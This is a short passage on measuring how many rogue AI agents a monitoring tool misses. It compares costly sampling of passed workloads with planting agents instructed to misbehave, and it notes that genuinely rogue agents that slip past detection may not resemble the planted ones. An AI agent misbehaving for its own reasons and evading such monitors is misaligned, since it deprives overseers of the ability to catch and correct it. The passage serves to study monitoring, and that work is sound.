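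It takes much more work to learn how many rogue agents a tool misses. If the tool caught half of them, about one in 20,000 of the workloads it passed as harmless would be rogue, so investigators would have to examine roughly 20,000 in full to expect to find one. They can instead plant agents instructed to misbehave, which takes less work. If the tool caught 45 out of 50, its true detection rate for agents like those would probably be between 79 and 96 per cent. But an agent that misbehaves on instruction may not act like one that does so for its own reasons, and the agents that nobody has caught are the least likely to resemble the planted ones.
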